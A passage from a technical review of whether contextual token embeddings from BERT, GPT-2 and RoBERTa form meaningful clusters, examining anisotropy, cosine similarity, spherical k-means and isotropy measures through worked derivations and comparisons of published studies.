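The clusters from BERT and GPT-2 also mix fewer parts of speech than those from LDA. Thompson and Mimno calculated the entropy of the parts of speech among each cluster's top 20 words, which is 0 if all 20 are the same part of speech. The median was 1.11 for LDA, 0.86 for BERT and 0.73 for GPT-2.

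Only BERT's layer 12 and GPT-2's layer 11 were tested on the court opinions and reviews. Both gave meaningful clusters. At 500 clusters, both had higher external coherence than LDA on the court opinions and about the same on the reviews, while LDA did best with fewer clusters. BERT's clusters were the most distinct on both collections. On the court opinions, they were good enough to show trends over time, such as fewer references to labour unions and more to firearms and patents. These results confirm that the better layers work on other kinds of text, but RoBERTa and GPT-2's last layer, which failed on the Wikipedia articles, were not tested on the other collections.

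### The claim about near-perfect similarity

Thompson and Mimno tested several layers because they expected, based on Ethayarajh's measurements, that near-perfect similarity would leave only the corpus word distribution. They do not show mathematically why high similarity would have this effect, and they did not change a layer's anisotropy while keeping everything else the same. Their evidence is one layer in which a very high mean cosine and poor clusters occur together. That layer also differs from the others in ways that have nothing to do with the mean cosine, since it comes right before the model's prediction and its vectors have passed through the final normalisation.

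RoBERTa's results do not fill this gap. Ethayarajh had not measured RoBERTa, and Thompson and Mimno do not attribute its poor clusters to anisotropy. They consider its tokenization an unlikely cause because GPT-2 uses the same method. Timkey and van Schijndel later found that the mean cosine similarity in RoBERTa's layer 10 is only slightly above that in GPT-2's layer 11, which gave good clusters. Neither value is close to perfect similarity, so RoBERTa's failure does not follow from the claim as worded.

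### Why was the entropy low?

One of the reported scores does not fit the idea that GPT-2's last-layer clusters copy the corpus. Thompson and Mimno describe these clusters as homogeneous, with low word entropy. But a cluster that copies the corpus has the same entropy as the corpus, which is high. More generally, if each cluster counts in proportion to its size,

Σ_z Pr(z) H(z) = H(W) − I(W; Z)

H(W) is the entropy of word types in the whole corpus. I(W; Z) is the mutual information, or how much knowing a token's cluster reduces uncertainty about its word type. It is never negative, and it is 0 only when every cluster has the same mix of word types as the corpus. Complete collapse therefore gives the highest possible size-weighted average entropy. In the music and war example, the average is 0.94 before collapse and 1.57 after it.

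The low entropy therefore rules out complete collapse, unless "low" is a mistake. That seems unlikely, because "homogeneous" means the same thing. Thompson and Mimno also write that entropy improved in layers 10 and 11, but this doesn't show whether "low" is correct. They consider both very low and very high entropy bad, so the improvement could be a rise or a fall.

A more likely explanation is that many clusters contained the same few common words. Suppose that 400 of 500 clusters hold just 5% of all tokens and contain only the same 20 words in equal shares. Each of these clusters has an entropy of log 20, or 3.0, and an exclusivity of at most 1/400. If the other 100 clusters all have the same broad word distribution, with an entropy of 8, the simple average over the 500 clusters is 4.0. The average weighted by cluster size is 7.75, while the entropy of the corpus is at most 7.95.

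In this example, the average cluster looks narrow, but nearly all tokens are in clusters that resemble the corpus. This would explain why entropy and exclusivity are both low, and why internal coherence is fairly good, since common words often occur in the same documents. This explanation assumes that the reported entropy is a simple average over clusters, which would be consistent with how Thompson and Mimno present their other scores.

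The narrow clusters could also hold a larger share of the tokens, but low exclusivity limits how large that share can be. If the 500 clusters had only ten distinct word distributions, the mutual information could not exceed log 10, or 2.3. The size-weighted average of the clusters' entropies would then be at most 2.3 below the entropy of the corpus. Calculating this average for GPT-2's last layer would show directly how close the clusters came to collapse.

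### Reducing the vectors to 100 dimensions

Storing 768 numbers for each of several million tokens takes a lot of memory, so Thompson and Mimno tested two ways of shortening the vectors from BERT's layer 12 and GPT-2's layer 11. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most. Sparse random projection combines the coordinates at random, independently of the data.

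Thompson and Mimno used PCA to reduce the vectors to 100 dimensions with little loss. Internal coherence improved and external coherence hardly changed. The very narrow clusters also disappeared. Before the reduction, 10 BERT clusters and 7 GPT-2 clusters had too few usable top words, and afterward none did. They suspect that the reduction smooths out "spikes" in the space that otherwise attract small clusters. Reducing the vectors further made the clusters more general and less distinct. Random projection gave lower coherence than PCA, especially for BERT.

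PCA normally subtracts the shared vector first, so spherical k-means compares the remainders, but this is probably not why PCA did better. Thompson and Mimno also subtracted the mean from the randomly projected vectors, and it made no significant difference. The shared vector therefore does not seem to have hindered clustering much in these two layers. They do not report the same test for GPT-2's last layer or for RoBERTa, where it would have been more informative.

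### Sentences and documents

Other studies have tested parts of these results, but none repeats the comparison of token clusters across all three models. The closest is slightly older and uses whole sentences. In *Unsupervised Domain Clusters in Pretrained Language Models*, Aharoni and Goldberg (2020) averaged the last-layer token vectors in each of 10,000 sentences, split evenly between film subtitles, medical texts, EU law, the Koran and software manuals.

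A Gaussian mixture model grouped the sentences into clusters, describing each cluster by its centre and its spread in each direction. The table shows purity, the share of sentences that come from the most common source in their cluster.

| Model | Clusters | Purity without PCA | Purity with PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 5 | 86% | 88% |
| BERT-base | 15 | 86% | 88% |
| RoBERTa-base | 5 | 70% | 79% |
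| RoBERTa-base | 15 | 81% | 87% |
| GPT-2 | 5 | 38% | 70% |
| GPT-2 | 15 | 41% | 83% |

Without PCA, BERT and GPT-2 rank in the same order as they do for tokens, but PCA roughly doubles GPT-2's purity. GPT-2's last layer must therefore contain a good deal of information about the kind of text, even though clustering the full vectors does not reveal it. The improvement must come from leaving out dimensions rather than from subtracting the shared vector, because shifting all the vectors by the same amount does not change the clusters a Gaussian mixture model finds.

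RoBERTa did much better here than in the token experiment. However, telling subtitles from EU law is easier than finding 500 topics, and averaging over a sentence removes much of the variation between individual words.

Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Neural Topic Modelling Better than Clustering?*, clustered whole documents with k-means and again found that RoBERTa performed worse than BERT. On 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online discussions, topic uniqueness was 0.385 for RoBERTa and 0.562 for BERT. Coherence, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.028 for RoBERTa and 0.118 for BERT.

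The gap between RoBERTa and BERT nearly vanished when both models had additional contrastive training, which pulls two encodings of the same sentence together and pushes encodings of different sentences apart. Topic uniqueness was then 0.696 for RoBERTa and 0.677 for BERT, and coherence was 0.142 and 0.147. RoBERTa's architecture and vocabulary therefore don't prevent good clusters, at least for documents.

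Zhang and colleagues also criticise describing a cluster by its most frequent words, because the same words may be frequent in other clusters. In one test, they kept the clustering method the same but favoured words that were rare in other clusters, and topic uniqueness rose from 0.442 to 0.689. A low score for distinctness can thus come partly from how researchers choose the top words. This does not explain the gap between BERT and RoBERTa in the experiment by Thompson and Mimno, who treated both models alike.

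### Other token clusterings

Clustering tokens is still common. Angelov and Inkpen (2024), in *Topic Modeling*, use contextual token embeddings for topic models, and *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) describes using k-means to group 3.9 million tokens into 64 clusters. Talebpour, Garcia Seco de Herrera and Jameel (2023), in *Topics in Contextualised Attention Embeddings*, follow up Thompson and Mimno's work directly, but cluster attention weights from BERT and a smaller version of it rather than layer outputs.

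Human judgements support the good result for BERT. *Discovering Latent Concepts Learned in BERT* (Dalvi, Khan and colleagues, 2022) sorted about 210,000 tokens from BERT's last layer into 1,000 clusters using hierarchical clustering, which starts with every token on its own and repeatedly merges the groups whose merger adds the least variance. Annotators looked at 279 of the clusters and found 243 (87.1%) meaningful. The standard was looser than for topics, because a shared suffix or hyphen also counted as meaningful.

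Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2022) write in *Topic Discovery via Latent Space Clustering of Pretrained Language Model Representations* that k-means with about 100 clusters gives unstable, low-quality results on BERT's token vectors. When they plotted 3,000 tokens from news articles and 3,000 from restaurant and business reviews, they saw no clearly separate groups. They also argue that BERT's training assumes one cluster for each of the roughly 30,000 items in its vocabulary, which is far too many for topics.

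This argument is not very strong. Thousands of small clusters can form larger groups, for example if the clusters for "guitar" and "album" lie close together. Meng and colleagues' comparison tables also don't include plain k-means on BERT tokens. Thompson and Mimno measured it and found that its external coherence was level with LDA's at 100 clusters. RoBERTa is also trained to predict masked tokens, so the argument would apply equally to it and cannot explain why RoBERTa did so much worse than BERT.

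Sajjad, Durrani and colleagues (2022) obtained a much better result for RoBERTa in *Analyzing Encoded Concepts in Transformer Language Models*. They grouped news tokens from each layer of seven models, not including GPT-2, into 1,000 clusters. They counted a cluster as a match if at least 90% of its words belonged to a known category, such as a part of speech or a group of related words in a dictionary. Averaged over the layers, 50.1% of clusters matched for RoBERTa, 47.2% for the cased version of BERT and 43.6% for XLNet.

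Their method differs from Thompson and Mimno's in several ways that could have helped RoBERTa:

- They used straight-line distance, which does not change when a shared vector is added to every token.
- They included at most ten occurrences of each word type, so common words could not dominate the clusters.
- A narrow cluster such as "game", "games" and "Game" would count as a success, because all its words are nouns.

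The comparison therefore shows that RoBERTa's token vectors can form interpretable groups, but it doesn't overturn the earlier result. It also makes it plausible that the shared vector caused spherical k-means to fail, though any of the other differences could be responsible.

RoBERTa's input embeddings cluster reasonably well too. In *Word Meanings in Transformer Language Models*, Grindrod and Grindrod (2025) used k-means to sort the 50,265 entries of RoBERTa's embedding table into 200 clusters. They inspected the clusters and judged 67 to be clearly united by meaning, such as clothing, family members or sports teams. Another 59 contained only symbols and parts of words, and 25 had ten entries or fewer. Very small clusters therefore occur even at the input, before the transformer blocks have added any context.

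## Does near-perfect cosine similarity by itself destroy clusters?

Near-perfect cosine similarity does not by itself destroy clusters. A long vector shared by all token embeddings pushes every cosine similarity towards 1, but it preserves the differences between tokens, which spherical k-means can still use to group them. Clusters collapse when the largest of these differences are unrelated to the words, which can happen whether the mean cosine similarity is high or low.

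### What a shared vector does to cosine similarity

The simple model from the background section treats each token's vector as x = m + e, where the remainder e is perpendicular to the shared vector m and r times as long. Let θ be the angle between the remainders of two tokens x and y. The dot product of the two vectors is then ‖m‖²(1 + r² cos θ), and the product of their lengths is ‖m‖²(1 + r²), so

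cos(x, y) = (1 + r² cos θ)/(1 + r²)

If cos θ averages zero, the mean cosine is c = 1/(1 + r²), and the formula becomes

cos(x, y) = c + (1 − c) cos θ

A longer shared vector raises c and shrinks the gaps between pairs, but it can't change their order.

| Mean cosine | Similarity if cos θ = 0.8 | If cos θ = 0 | If cos θ = −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.100 |
| 0.9 | 0.980 | 0.900 | 0.820 |
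| 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.990 | 0.982 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99998 | 0.99990 | 0.99982 |

When the mean cosine similarity is 0.99, two tokens have a similarity of 0.998 if their remainders (what is left after subtracting the mean vector) are closely aligned, and 0.990 if their remainders are unrelated. A clustering algorithm only compares similarities with one another, so it can still use this difference even though it is small relative to 1.

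### Spherical k-means with a long shared vector

A shared vector doesn't affect ordinary k-means, because it cancels when one vector is subtracted from another. It does affect spherical k-means, but as r shrinks, spherical k-means approaches ordinary k-means on the remainders.

To see why, choose units in which the shared vector has length 1. The centre of a cluster then points in the direction m + g, where g is the average remainder of the tokens in the cluster. The cosine similarity between a token and this centre is

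(1 + e · g) / (‖x‖ √(1 + ‖g‖²))

The token's length ‖x‖ is the same for every centre, so it does not affect which centre wins. For small r, 1/√(1 + ‖g‖²) is about 1 − ‖g‖²/2. Multiplying this by the numerator and dropping the smallest terms leaves

1 + e · g − ‖g‖²/2 = 1 + ‖e‖²/2 − ‖e − g‖²/2

Only the last term depends on the centre, so the centre with the highest cosine similarity is the one whose average remainder g is closest to e in Euclidean distance. This is the assignment rule of ordinary k-means. Geometrically, the tokens occupy such a small patch of the sphere that it is almost flat.

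The dropped terms are about r² times as large as the ones kept. This ratio is 1% at a mean cosine of 0.99 and 13% at 0.885, the value for GPT-2's last layer.

If ordinary k-means finds good clusters after the shared vector is subtracted from the embeddings, spherical k-means will find almost the same clusters in the original embeddings, however long the shared vector is. Near-perfect similarity alone therefore does not support Thompson and Mimno's claim that it leaves only the corpus word distribution.

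### Rounding, thresholds and unequal lengths

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so extremely high similarities can round to the same value. Just below 1, neighbouring numbers are about 0.00000006 apart in the standard 32-bit format, but 0.0005 and 0.004 apart in the two common 16-bit formats. At a mean cosine of 0.9999, all similarities lie between 0.9998 and 1, and both 16-bit formats round them all to 1. The 32-bit format still has more than 3,000 distinct values in that range. Rounding is therefore unlikely to matter for BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, whose mean cosines don't exceed 0.9 in Timkey and van Schijndel's data.

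Methods with a fixed similarity threshold are more fragile than spherical k-means, which has no such threshold. If the mean cosine is 0.99, a rule that links all pairs above 0.9 puts every token in one group, even though the ranking of pairs by similarity is unchanged.

The order of the pairs can change if the remainders have unequal lengths. Suppose two tokens have remainders at right angles, each 0.02 times as long as the shared vector. Their cosine similarity is 0.9996. Two other tokens have remainders five times as long, with a cosine of 0.8 between them. Their cosine similarity is lower, at 0.998, although their remainders point in much more similar directions. When cosine similarities are close to 1, they rank pairs by the distance between the remainders rather than the angle, so tokens with short remainders look similar to everything.

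Remainders can also differ along the shared vector. These differences change the length of a token's embedding but barely change its direction, so spherical k-means loses any information they carry.

### A collapse caused by one coordinate

Near-perfect cosine similarity does not by itself destroy clusters. Suppose a corpus has equal numbers of music and war tokens, with every music token embedded at (100, 1) and every war token at (100, −1). The mean cosine similarity is 0.9999, yet spherical k-means with two clusters separates the topics perfectly.

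Now add a third coordinate that is 5 for half the tokens of each word type and −5 for the other half. It might reflect the token's position in the text or the model's prediction of the next token, but it is unrelated to the topic.

| | Topic coordinate only | With the unrelated coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| Vectors | (100, ±1, 0) | (100, ±1, ±5) |
| Mean cosine | 0.9999 | 0.997 |
| IsoScore | 0 | 0.04 |
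| Best two clusters | Music and war | +5 and −5, with both topics in each |
| Exclusivity of "guitar" | 1 | 0.5 |
| Word entropy of each cluster | 0.94 | 1.57 |

The average squared distance between a token's remainder and its cluster's centre is 1 after splitting on the unrelated coordinate and 25 after splitting on the topic. An algorithm that keeps the best of several random starts therefore splits on the unrelated coordinate. Each cluster then has exactly the same word distribution as the corpus, which is the collapse Thompson and Mimno predicted.

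The change that destroys the clusters also makes the cloud less anisotropic by both standard measures, since the mean cosine falls and IsoScore, which is based on variance, rises. Subtracting the shared vector does not restore the clusters. After the subtraction, two tokens from different topics have a cosine similarity of 0.92 if they are on the same side of the unrelated coordinate, and two from the same topic have −0.92 if they are on opposite sides.

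If the unrelated coordinate follows a normal distribution instead of taking just two values, splitting it at its mean removes about 64% of its variance. When its standard deviation exceeds 1.25, this split removes more variance than splitting the topic coordinate does.

Using more clusters would solve part of the problem. With four, the algorithm finds a music cluster and a war cluster on each side of the unrelated coordinate. Each cluster is about one topic again, with an entropy of 0.94, but each topic has two clusters, so the exclusivity of "guitar" is still 0.5. Thompson and Mimno reported this combination of low entropy and low exclusivity for GPT-2's last layer, so duplicate clusters are another possible explanation for their result, besides the one in the previous section.

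### From 52 clusters to two

A similar change occurs in real data. *Where A Small Language Model Helps in Invoice Categorisation* (Ceccherini, Lawson and Salhan, 2026) clusters 2,168 invoices using DeBERTa, a relative of BERT. Each invoice's vector came from a marker token at the start of the text. A short version of the text gave only the vendor, date and price, and a longer one added the items bought.

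They ran k-means with up to 60 clusters and kept the number with the highest average silhouette score. For each point, this score compares the average distance a to the rest of its own cluster with the average distance b to the nearest other cluster:

silhouette = (b − a)/max(a, b)

A score near 1 means a tight, well-separated cluster.

| Text | Mean cosine | Dimensions holding 80% of the variance | Best number of clusters |
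|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.999 | 10 | 52 |
| Long | 0.992 | 1 | 2 |

The vectors with the higher mean cosine had many more clusters. With the longer text, as in the worked example, the mean cosine fell slightly while one unhelpful direction came to hold most of the variance. The two clusters in the longer text only separated vectors with large norms from those with small norms.

The parallel isn't exact because Ceccherini and colleagues appear to have used ordinary k-means, which can separate vectors by length, whereas spherical k-means ignores length. They also do not report whether the 52 clusters matched vendors or types of purchase, so the higher number need not mean better clusters.

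The collapsed vectors still contained useful information about the categories, even though k-means did not find it. Ceccherini and colleagues trained a classifier on the unchanged vectors and scored it with F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. For accountancy fees, the score was 0.88 with the long text and 0.23 with the short one. For payments to subcontractors, it was 0.68 and 0.29. These scores are evidence against their suggestion that the marker token averages over so many words that the signal disappears completely.

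### GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa

The two worked cases suggest checking which coordinates vary, rather than how similar the tokens are on average. The table compares Timkey and van Schijndel's measurements with Thompson and Mimno's clustering results. The fourth column gives the r² for straight-line distances introduced earlier, computed after deleting the highest-variance coordinates. Constant coordinates don't affect this r².

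| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share of the mean cosine from the top coordinate | Distance r² after deletion | Clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 10 | 0.498 | 0.326 | 0.022 | Mostly good |
| GPT-2, 11 | 0.640 | 0.275 | 0.974 | Good |
| GPT-2, 12 | 0.885 | 0.763 | 0.333 | Poor |
| BERT, 10 | 0.396 | 0.817 | 0.761 | Good |
| BERT, 11 | 0.506 | 0.884 | 0.433 | Good |
| BERT, 12 | 0.370 | 0.686 | 0.989 | Good |
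| RoBERTa, 10 | 0.689 | 0.698 | Unreliable | Poor |
| RoBERTa, 11 | 0.696 | 0.666 | Unreliable | Poor |
| RoBERTa, 12 | 0.745 | 0.663 | Unreliable | Poor |

In these nine layers, the mean cosine is at most 0.640 wherever the clusters are good and at least 0.689 wherever they are poor. But the layers come from only three models, and only GPT-2 has layers of both kinds. Moving from 0.640 to 0.689 also changes r only slightly, from 0.75 to 0.67, and the derivation gives no reason to expect clusters to fail there. The mean cosine may be a useful warning sign in this experiment without causing the poor clusters.

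Dominance by a single coordinate does not distinguish the layers where clustering failed from those where it did not. The top coordinate contributes more to the mean cosine in BERT's layer 11, which did not fail, than in any of the layers that did.

The distance column fits the worked cases better. In GPT-2, distances between tokens hardly depend on the top coordinates in layer 11, which clustered well, but depend heavily on them in layer 12, which did not. A few first tokens probably explain the low value in layer 10, but they are unlikely to explain the one in layer 12, because the final normalisation limits extreme vector lengths there. Timkey and van Schijndel also found that the rogue coordinates in GPT-2's last layer have exceptionally high variance, and that one to three coordinates still controlled the variation in cosine similarity after they subtracted the mean. GPT-2's last layer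 therefore resembles the worked example with the unrelated coordinate, although none of these studies showed that its high-variance coordinates are unrelated to topic.

Evidence from sentences also suggests that variance matters more than the mean cosine. In *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, Parupudi (2026) tested how well different similarity measures match labels for sentence pairs, using 19 models and seven datasets. Rank-based measures and sums of absolute differences, which limit the influence of any one coordinate, beat cosine similarity on only some models. Across the models, the improvement over cosine similarity correlated at 0.95 with the share of variance in the single most variable coordinate, and at 0.69 with the mean cosine. Without GPT-2, an extreme case, the first correlation falls to 0.91. The difference between the two predictors is less clear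 with rank correlations.

Cosine similarity can work well even when the mean cosine is high. Sentence vectors from E5-large have a mean cosine of 0.70, but their most variable coordinate accounts for only 0.2% of the variance, and cosine similarity worked about as well as any alternative. Qwen2.5-7B has a lower mean cosine, 0.57, but one coordinate accounts for 15% of the variance, and the best alternative's rank correlation with the labels was 0.067 higher than cosine similarity's.

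Among the three models in the clustering experiment, the top coordinate held 41% of the variance in GPT-2, 8.4% in RoBERTa and 1.5% in BERT. RoBERTa's poor clusters fit this order, but these figures are for sentence vectors. If GPT-2's sentence vectors average in an extreme first token, the top coordinate could partly reflect sentence length, because that token has less weight in a longer sentence.

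Parupudi also removed the ten directions with the most variance. In the nine models with concentrated variance, the average correlation between cosine similarity and the labels rose from 0.324 to 0.417, and 87% of the alternatives' advantage disappeared. Removing ten random directions eliminated only 10% of the advantage. This supports a causal role for the high-variance directions, though removing them also removes any other information they carry.

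### Did removing frequent words help BERT?

In BERT's layer 11, one coordinate largely determines the cosine similarities and strongly affects the distances, yet embeddings from that layer clustered as well as those from the layers on either side.

Thompson and Mimno's filter for frequent words may be part of the reason. It probably removed full stops, where rogue coordinates often have unusual values, whereas Timkey and van Schijndel measured all tokens. If the coordinate in layer 11 is nearly constant for other tokens, it would have varied too little after filtering to harm the clusters. This is an inference, and neither study tested it.

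One common token could make a coordinate look dominant even if that coordinate hardly varied among the words that researchers want to cluster. For example, suppose that full stops make up 4% of tokens, that any pair with a full stop has a cosine similarity 0.4 lower because of the rogue coordinate, and that similarities otherwise have a standard deviation of 0.05. About 8% of random pairs would include a full stop, and they would account for roughly four-fifths of the variance in cosine similarity.

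Puccetti and colleagues linked the size of BERT's outliers to word frequency, so the filter may also have removed other tokens with extreme values. But they found that one type of outlier affects BERT's predictions most in the middle layers, where the link with frequency is strongest, while another type matters more towards the last layers, where the link is weaker. The filter might therefore help less in layers 10 to 12 than in earlier layers.

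The same filter did not help with RoBERTa or GPT-2's last layer, so something besides full stops must have varied there. In GPT-2, it may have been the next word. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (2025) found that outlier coordinates in the last layer of many language models help them predict frequent words, and that most of these coordinates are not outliers in earlier layers. Such a coordinate would depend on what comes after a token, so it could differ between "guitar" before "and" and "guitar" before a rare name. Removing frequent words from the clustering would therefore not make it constant.

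This would explain why GPT-2's clusters deteriorate suddenly in the last layer. But it fits poorly with the earlier finding that the coordinates dominating cosine similarity in that layer hardly affect GPT-2's predictions.

BERT's layer 11 might also have clustered well without the filter, because correlations between pairs can exaggerate the importance of one coordinate. For example, suppose there are 91 independent, normally distributed coordinates, one with a variance of 10 and the rest with a variance of 1. The first holds only 10% of the total variance. But each coordinate contributes to the variation in squared distances in proportion to the square of its variance, so the first contributes 100 out of 190, or 53%. Deleting it would give an r² of about 0.47, close to the value for BERT's layer 11, yet 90% of the variance would remain available for separating 50 or more clusters.

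Repeating Timkey and van Schijndel's measurement on the filtered tokens would distinguish between these explanations. If full stops are responsible, r² should rise sharply in BERT's layer 11 but stay low in GPT-2's layer 12.

### Isotropy and document clusters

Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023), in *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, tested whether more isotropic vectors give better clusters. They used five collections of 2,225 to 12,000 documents, each with 3 to 14 known classes such as news categories. The vectors came from BERT and RoBERTa, using either the last layer or the average of all layers.

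They then compared the original vectors with three ten-dimensional versions. One came from PCA and another from whitened PCA, which also rescales the directions it keeps to equal variance. The third came from UMAP, which builds a graph of each document's nearest neighbours and looks for a low-dimensional arrangement of the documents that preserves that graph.

This gave 80 combinations of model, layer choice, collection and version. Ait-Saada and Nadif clustered each one with k-means and spherical k-means, then scored the clusters against the known classes with two standard measures of agreement. They measured isotropy with the mean cosine and two measures based on the partition function.

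The correlations between isotropy and cluster quality ranged from −0.15 to 0.07, and none was statistically significant. Whitened PCA made the vectors much more isotropic and improved the clusters. UMAP usually made the vectors less isotropic, yet it improved the clusters even more. Averaging all layers also lowered isotropy but generally gave better results than using the last layer.

Ait-Saada and Nadif compared clustering on the original vectors with clustering after PCA. PCA usually subtracts the mean, which would bring the mean cosine close to zero, but their printed formula omits this step. PCA raised the mean cosine in every case, which suggests that the shared vector was still there. The clusters were about as good as before, even with spherical k-means. This is consistent with the derivation if the discarded directions contained little information about the classes.

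Isotropy could still affect clustering even though the correlations are near zero. With 80 independent observations, a correlation would need to reach about 0.22 to be significant, and these observations are not independent. Some collections are also easier to cluster than others, which could hide a relationship within each collection. UMAP changes much more about the vectors than their isotropy, so its success mainly shows that vectors with a high mean cosine can form good clusters.

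Documents, like Aharoni and Goldberg's sentences, are an easier test than tokens because their embeddings are averaged and they fall into a few broad classes. Every document also contains full stops, which affect each document's average similarly. The study also didn't test GPT-2, whose last layer prompted the original claim.

In *Is Anisotropy Really the Cause of BERT Embeddings not being Semantic?* (2022), Fuster Baggetto and Fresno found that anisotropy was not the root cause of BERT's poor performance on tests of meaning. Biases linked to word frequency, punctuation, capital letters and word pieces contributed to both the anisotropy and the poor performance, but did not fully explain either. Such biases could act like the unrelated coordinate in the worked example.

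### Can a space be isotropic and have clusters?

Mickus and Attieh argue that isotropy is incompatible with well-defined clusters. If they are right, good clusters require anisotropy. Their argument is about uneven variance, as measured by IsoScore, not about the vector that the embeddings share.

The proof has three steps:

1. A high silhouette score requires large distances between points in different clusters and small distances between points in the same cluster.
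2. IsoScore is highest when the variances V₁, …, V_d along the d main directions are equal. This is the same as maximising the cosine similarity between the list of variances and a list of ones.
3. Mickus and Attieh replace this cosine similarity with the sum of the variances, which is proportional to the sum of squared distances between all pairs of points. Maximising it requires large distances within clusters too, which conflicts with step 1.

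The third step fails because it leaves out the denominator of the cosine similarity. The full expression is

(V₁ + … + V_d) / (√d · √(V₁² + … + V_d²))

Doubling every distance multiplies the numerator and denominator by four, so the expression stays the same. Isotropy depends on how evenly the variance is spread, not on how much there is. Mickus and Attieh acknowledge that they ignore the denominator but still conclude that isotropic clouds cannot contain well-defined clusters.

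The two-dimensional counterexample from the background section extends to any number of dimensions. In d dimensions, it has one tight cluster at 1 and another at −1 on each axis, with the same number of points in each of the 2d clusters. The average is zero, every coordinate has the same variance and no two coordinates are correlated, so the IsoScore is 1. If all the points in each cluster coincide, the silhouette score is also 1.

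The example has 1,536 clusters in 768 dimensions, and they do not need to be perfectly tight. If the points scatter around their centres with a standard deviation of 0.001 in every coordinate, the variances remain equal and the silhouette score is still about 0.97.

Isotropy and tight clustering conflict when there are few clusters, as in the earlier example with 50. If K clusters have each shrunk to a single point, the IsoScore can be at most (K − 2)/(d − 1). In 768 dimensions, that limit is only 0.65 even with 500 clusters, and perfect isotropy requires at least 769.

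Even two groups can be easy to separate in a nearly isotropic space if each group is spread out. Suppose their centres are at 3 and −3 on one of 768 coordinates, and points scatter around them with a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate. A boundary halfway between the centres classifies 99.9% of points correctly, yet the IsoScore is 0.91. The silhouette score is only about 0.01, because scatter in the other 767 coordinates makes distances within a group almost as large as distances between groups. A classifier can therefore separate some groups that have a low silhouette score.

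Mickus and Attieh also tested their argument by training linear classifiers for 1,000 steps, adjusting the vectors along with the classifier so each point could move freely. In all four tasks, the silhouette score rose and the IsoScore fell.

| Task | Vectors | Correlation between silhouette and IsoScore |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | Sentences | −0.808 |
| Relation between two sentences | Sentences | −0.878 |
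| Part of speech | Words | −0.947 |
| Broad category of meaning | Words | −0.978 |

They found the same pattern with three sentence models on eight further tasks, where every correlation was below −0.838.

These correlations compare successive steps of the same training run. Any two quantities that change steadily in opposite directions have a strong negative correlation, whether or not one limits the other. The sentence tasks also have only two or three classes, so they fall within the range where tight clusters and isotropy conflict. The results show what happens when training pulls points towards a few labels, but they do not show that a layer with more even variance gives worse token clusters.

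Mickus and Attieh say that Ait-Saada and Nadif found that greater anisotropy leads to better clusters. This overstates the result, because the correlations in that study were all close to zero. The study also measured isotropy by the mean cosine and the partition function rather than by IsoScore.

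## When clusters do form, what do they group together?

Clusters of token vectors often group tokens by word rather than by meaning. In the early and middle layers of recent models, nearly all of a token's nearest neighbours are other occurrences of the same word. BERT's upper layers also group different words by grammar and meaning. But when researchers cluster the occurrences of a single word in those layers, the groups still follow its spelling and inflection more closely than its senses.

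### Neighbours that are the same word

Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, measured what share of a token's nearest neighbours are occurrences of the same word. They took four-sentence Wikipedia passages, cut each off at a noun in the fourth sentence and recorded that noun's vector in every layer. Each dataset had 10,000 vectors and varied surrounding sentences, but the number of different nouns ranged from one noun in 10,000 contexts to 10,000 nouns in one context each.

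For a noun that occurred m times, they looked at the m − 1 nearest neighbours of each occurrence. A share of 1 means that all the other occurrences of the noun are closer than any other noun. In early and middle layers, the share was close to 1 however many nouns the dataset contained. It fell in the later layers, most sharply in the datasets with the most nouns, where it ended at about 0.2 to 0.4. This agrees with Ethayarajh's earlier finding that occurrences of the same word are more alike than different words are, but less so in upper layers.

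Even 0.2 is far above chance, which is about 0.0002 with 5,000 nouns. The test is also very strict with that many nouns, because each occurs only twice. A token scores 1 if its nearest neighbour among the 9,999 others is the same noun's other occurrence, and 0 otherwise. The late-layer figures therefore depend on the dataset as well as the layer.

Osman and colleagues do not know exactly why the share falls. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, and the seven others (Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, DeepSeek-LLM-7B and four sizes of Pythia) all predict the next token. The last layers of such a model have to represent what comes next, which may bring different nouns together when the same words are likely to follow them. This explanation fits Adler and colleagues' finding that word type explains much less of the variance in GPT-2's later layers. BERT and RoBERTa learn to predict the token at the position itself,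 so their last layers may keep occurrences of the same word closer together.

The study mainly aimed to find out what estimates of intrinsic dimension measure. Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which vectors vary around a point. The estimator compares a token's distances to its k-th and (k/2)-th nearest neighbours. If k is 128 and there are 50 nouns, each occurring 200 times, all 128 neighbours can be the same noun, and the estimate describes how that noun varies with context. With 250 nouns, each occurs 40 times, so at least 89 of the 128 neighbours must be other nouns, and the estimate describes how nouns differ from one another. In all eight models, this change began as expected when the number of nouns reached 10,000/k, which is when each noun occurs k times.

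Unequal sampling can reverse a comparison between parts of speech. In Qwen3-8B, nouns seemed to vary in more dimensions than prepositions, but that sample had over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. With 25 words of each kind and 400 occurrences per word, prepositions varied in more dimensions.

The number of clusters has a similar effect. If the occurrences of each word lie close together, an algorithm with fewer clusters than words has to put different words in the same cluster, so the clusters show which words are alike. With many more clusters than words, it has to divide occurrences of the same word among several clusters, which then show how the use of that word varies.

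### Are the clusters themselves isotropic?

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, argue that anisotropy looks different within clusters. Discussing models such as BERT and ERNIE, they identify isolated clusters and low-dimensional manifolds (curved surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the full space). *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) describes their finding as local isotropy and says it suggests that the models can already use the full capacity of their embedding space.

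To test for local isotropy, researchers sort the vectors into clusters, subtract each cluster's average and measure what is left. According to Rajaee and Pilehvar, Cai and colleagues used cosine similarity for the last step. Subtracting the average usually brings the mean cosine close to zero, so a good result is almost guaranteed, even if the cluster is stretched along a single line.

Rajaee and Pilehvar repeated the test with the partition-function measure I(W), which also responds to uneven variance. A value of 1 means perfect isotropy. They ran k-means on the last layer of each model.

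| Clusters | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
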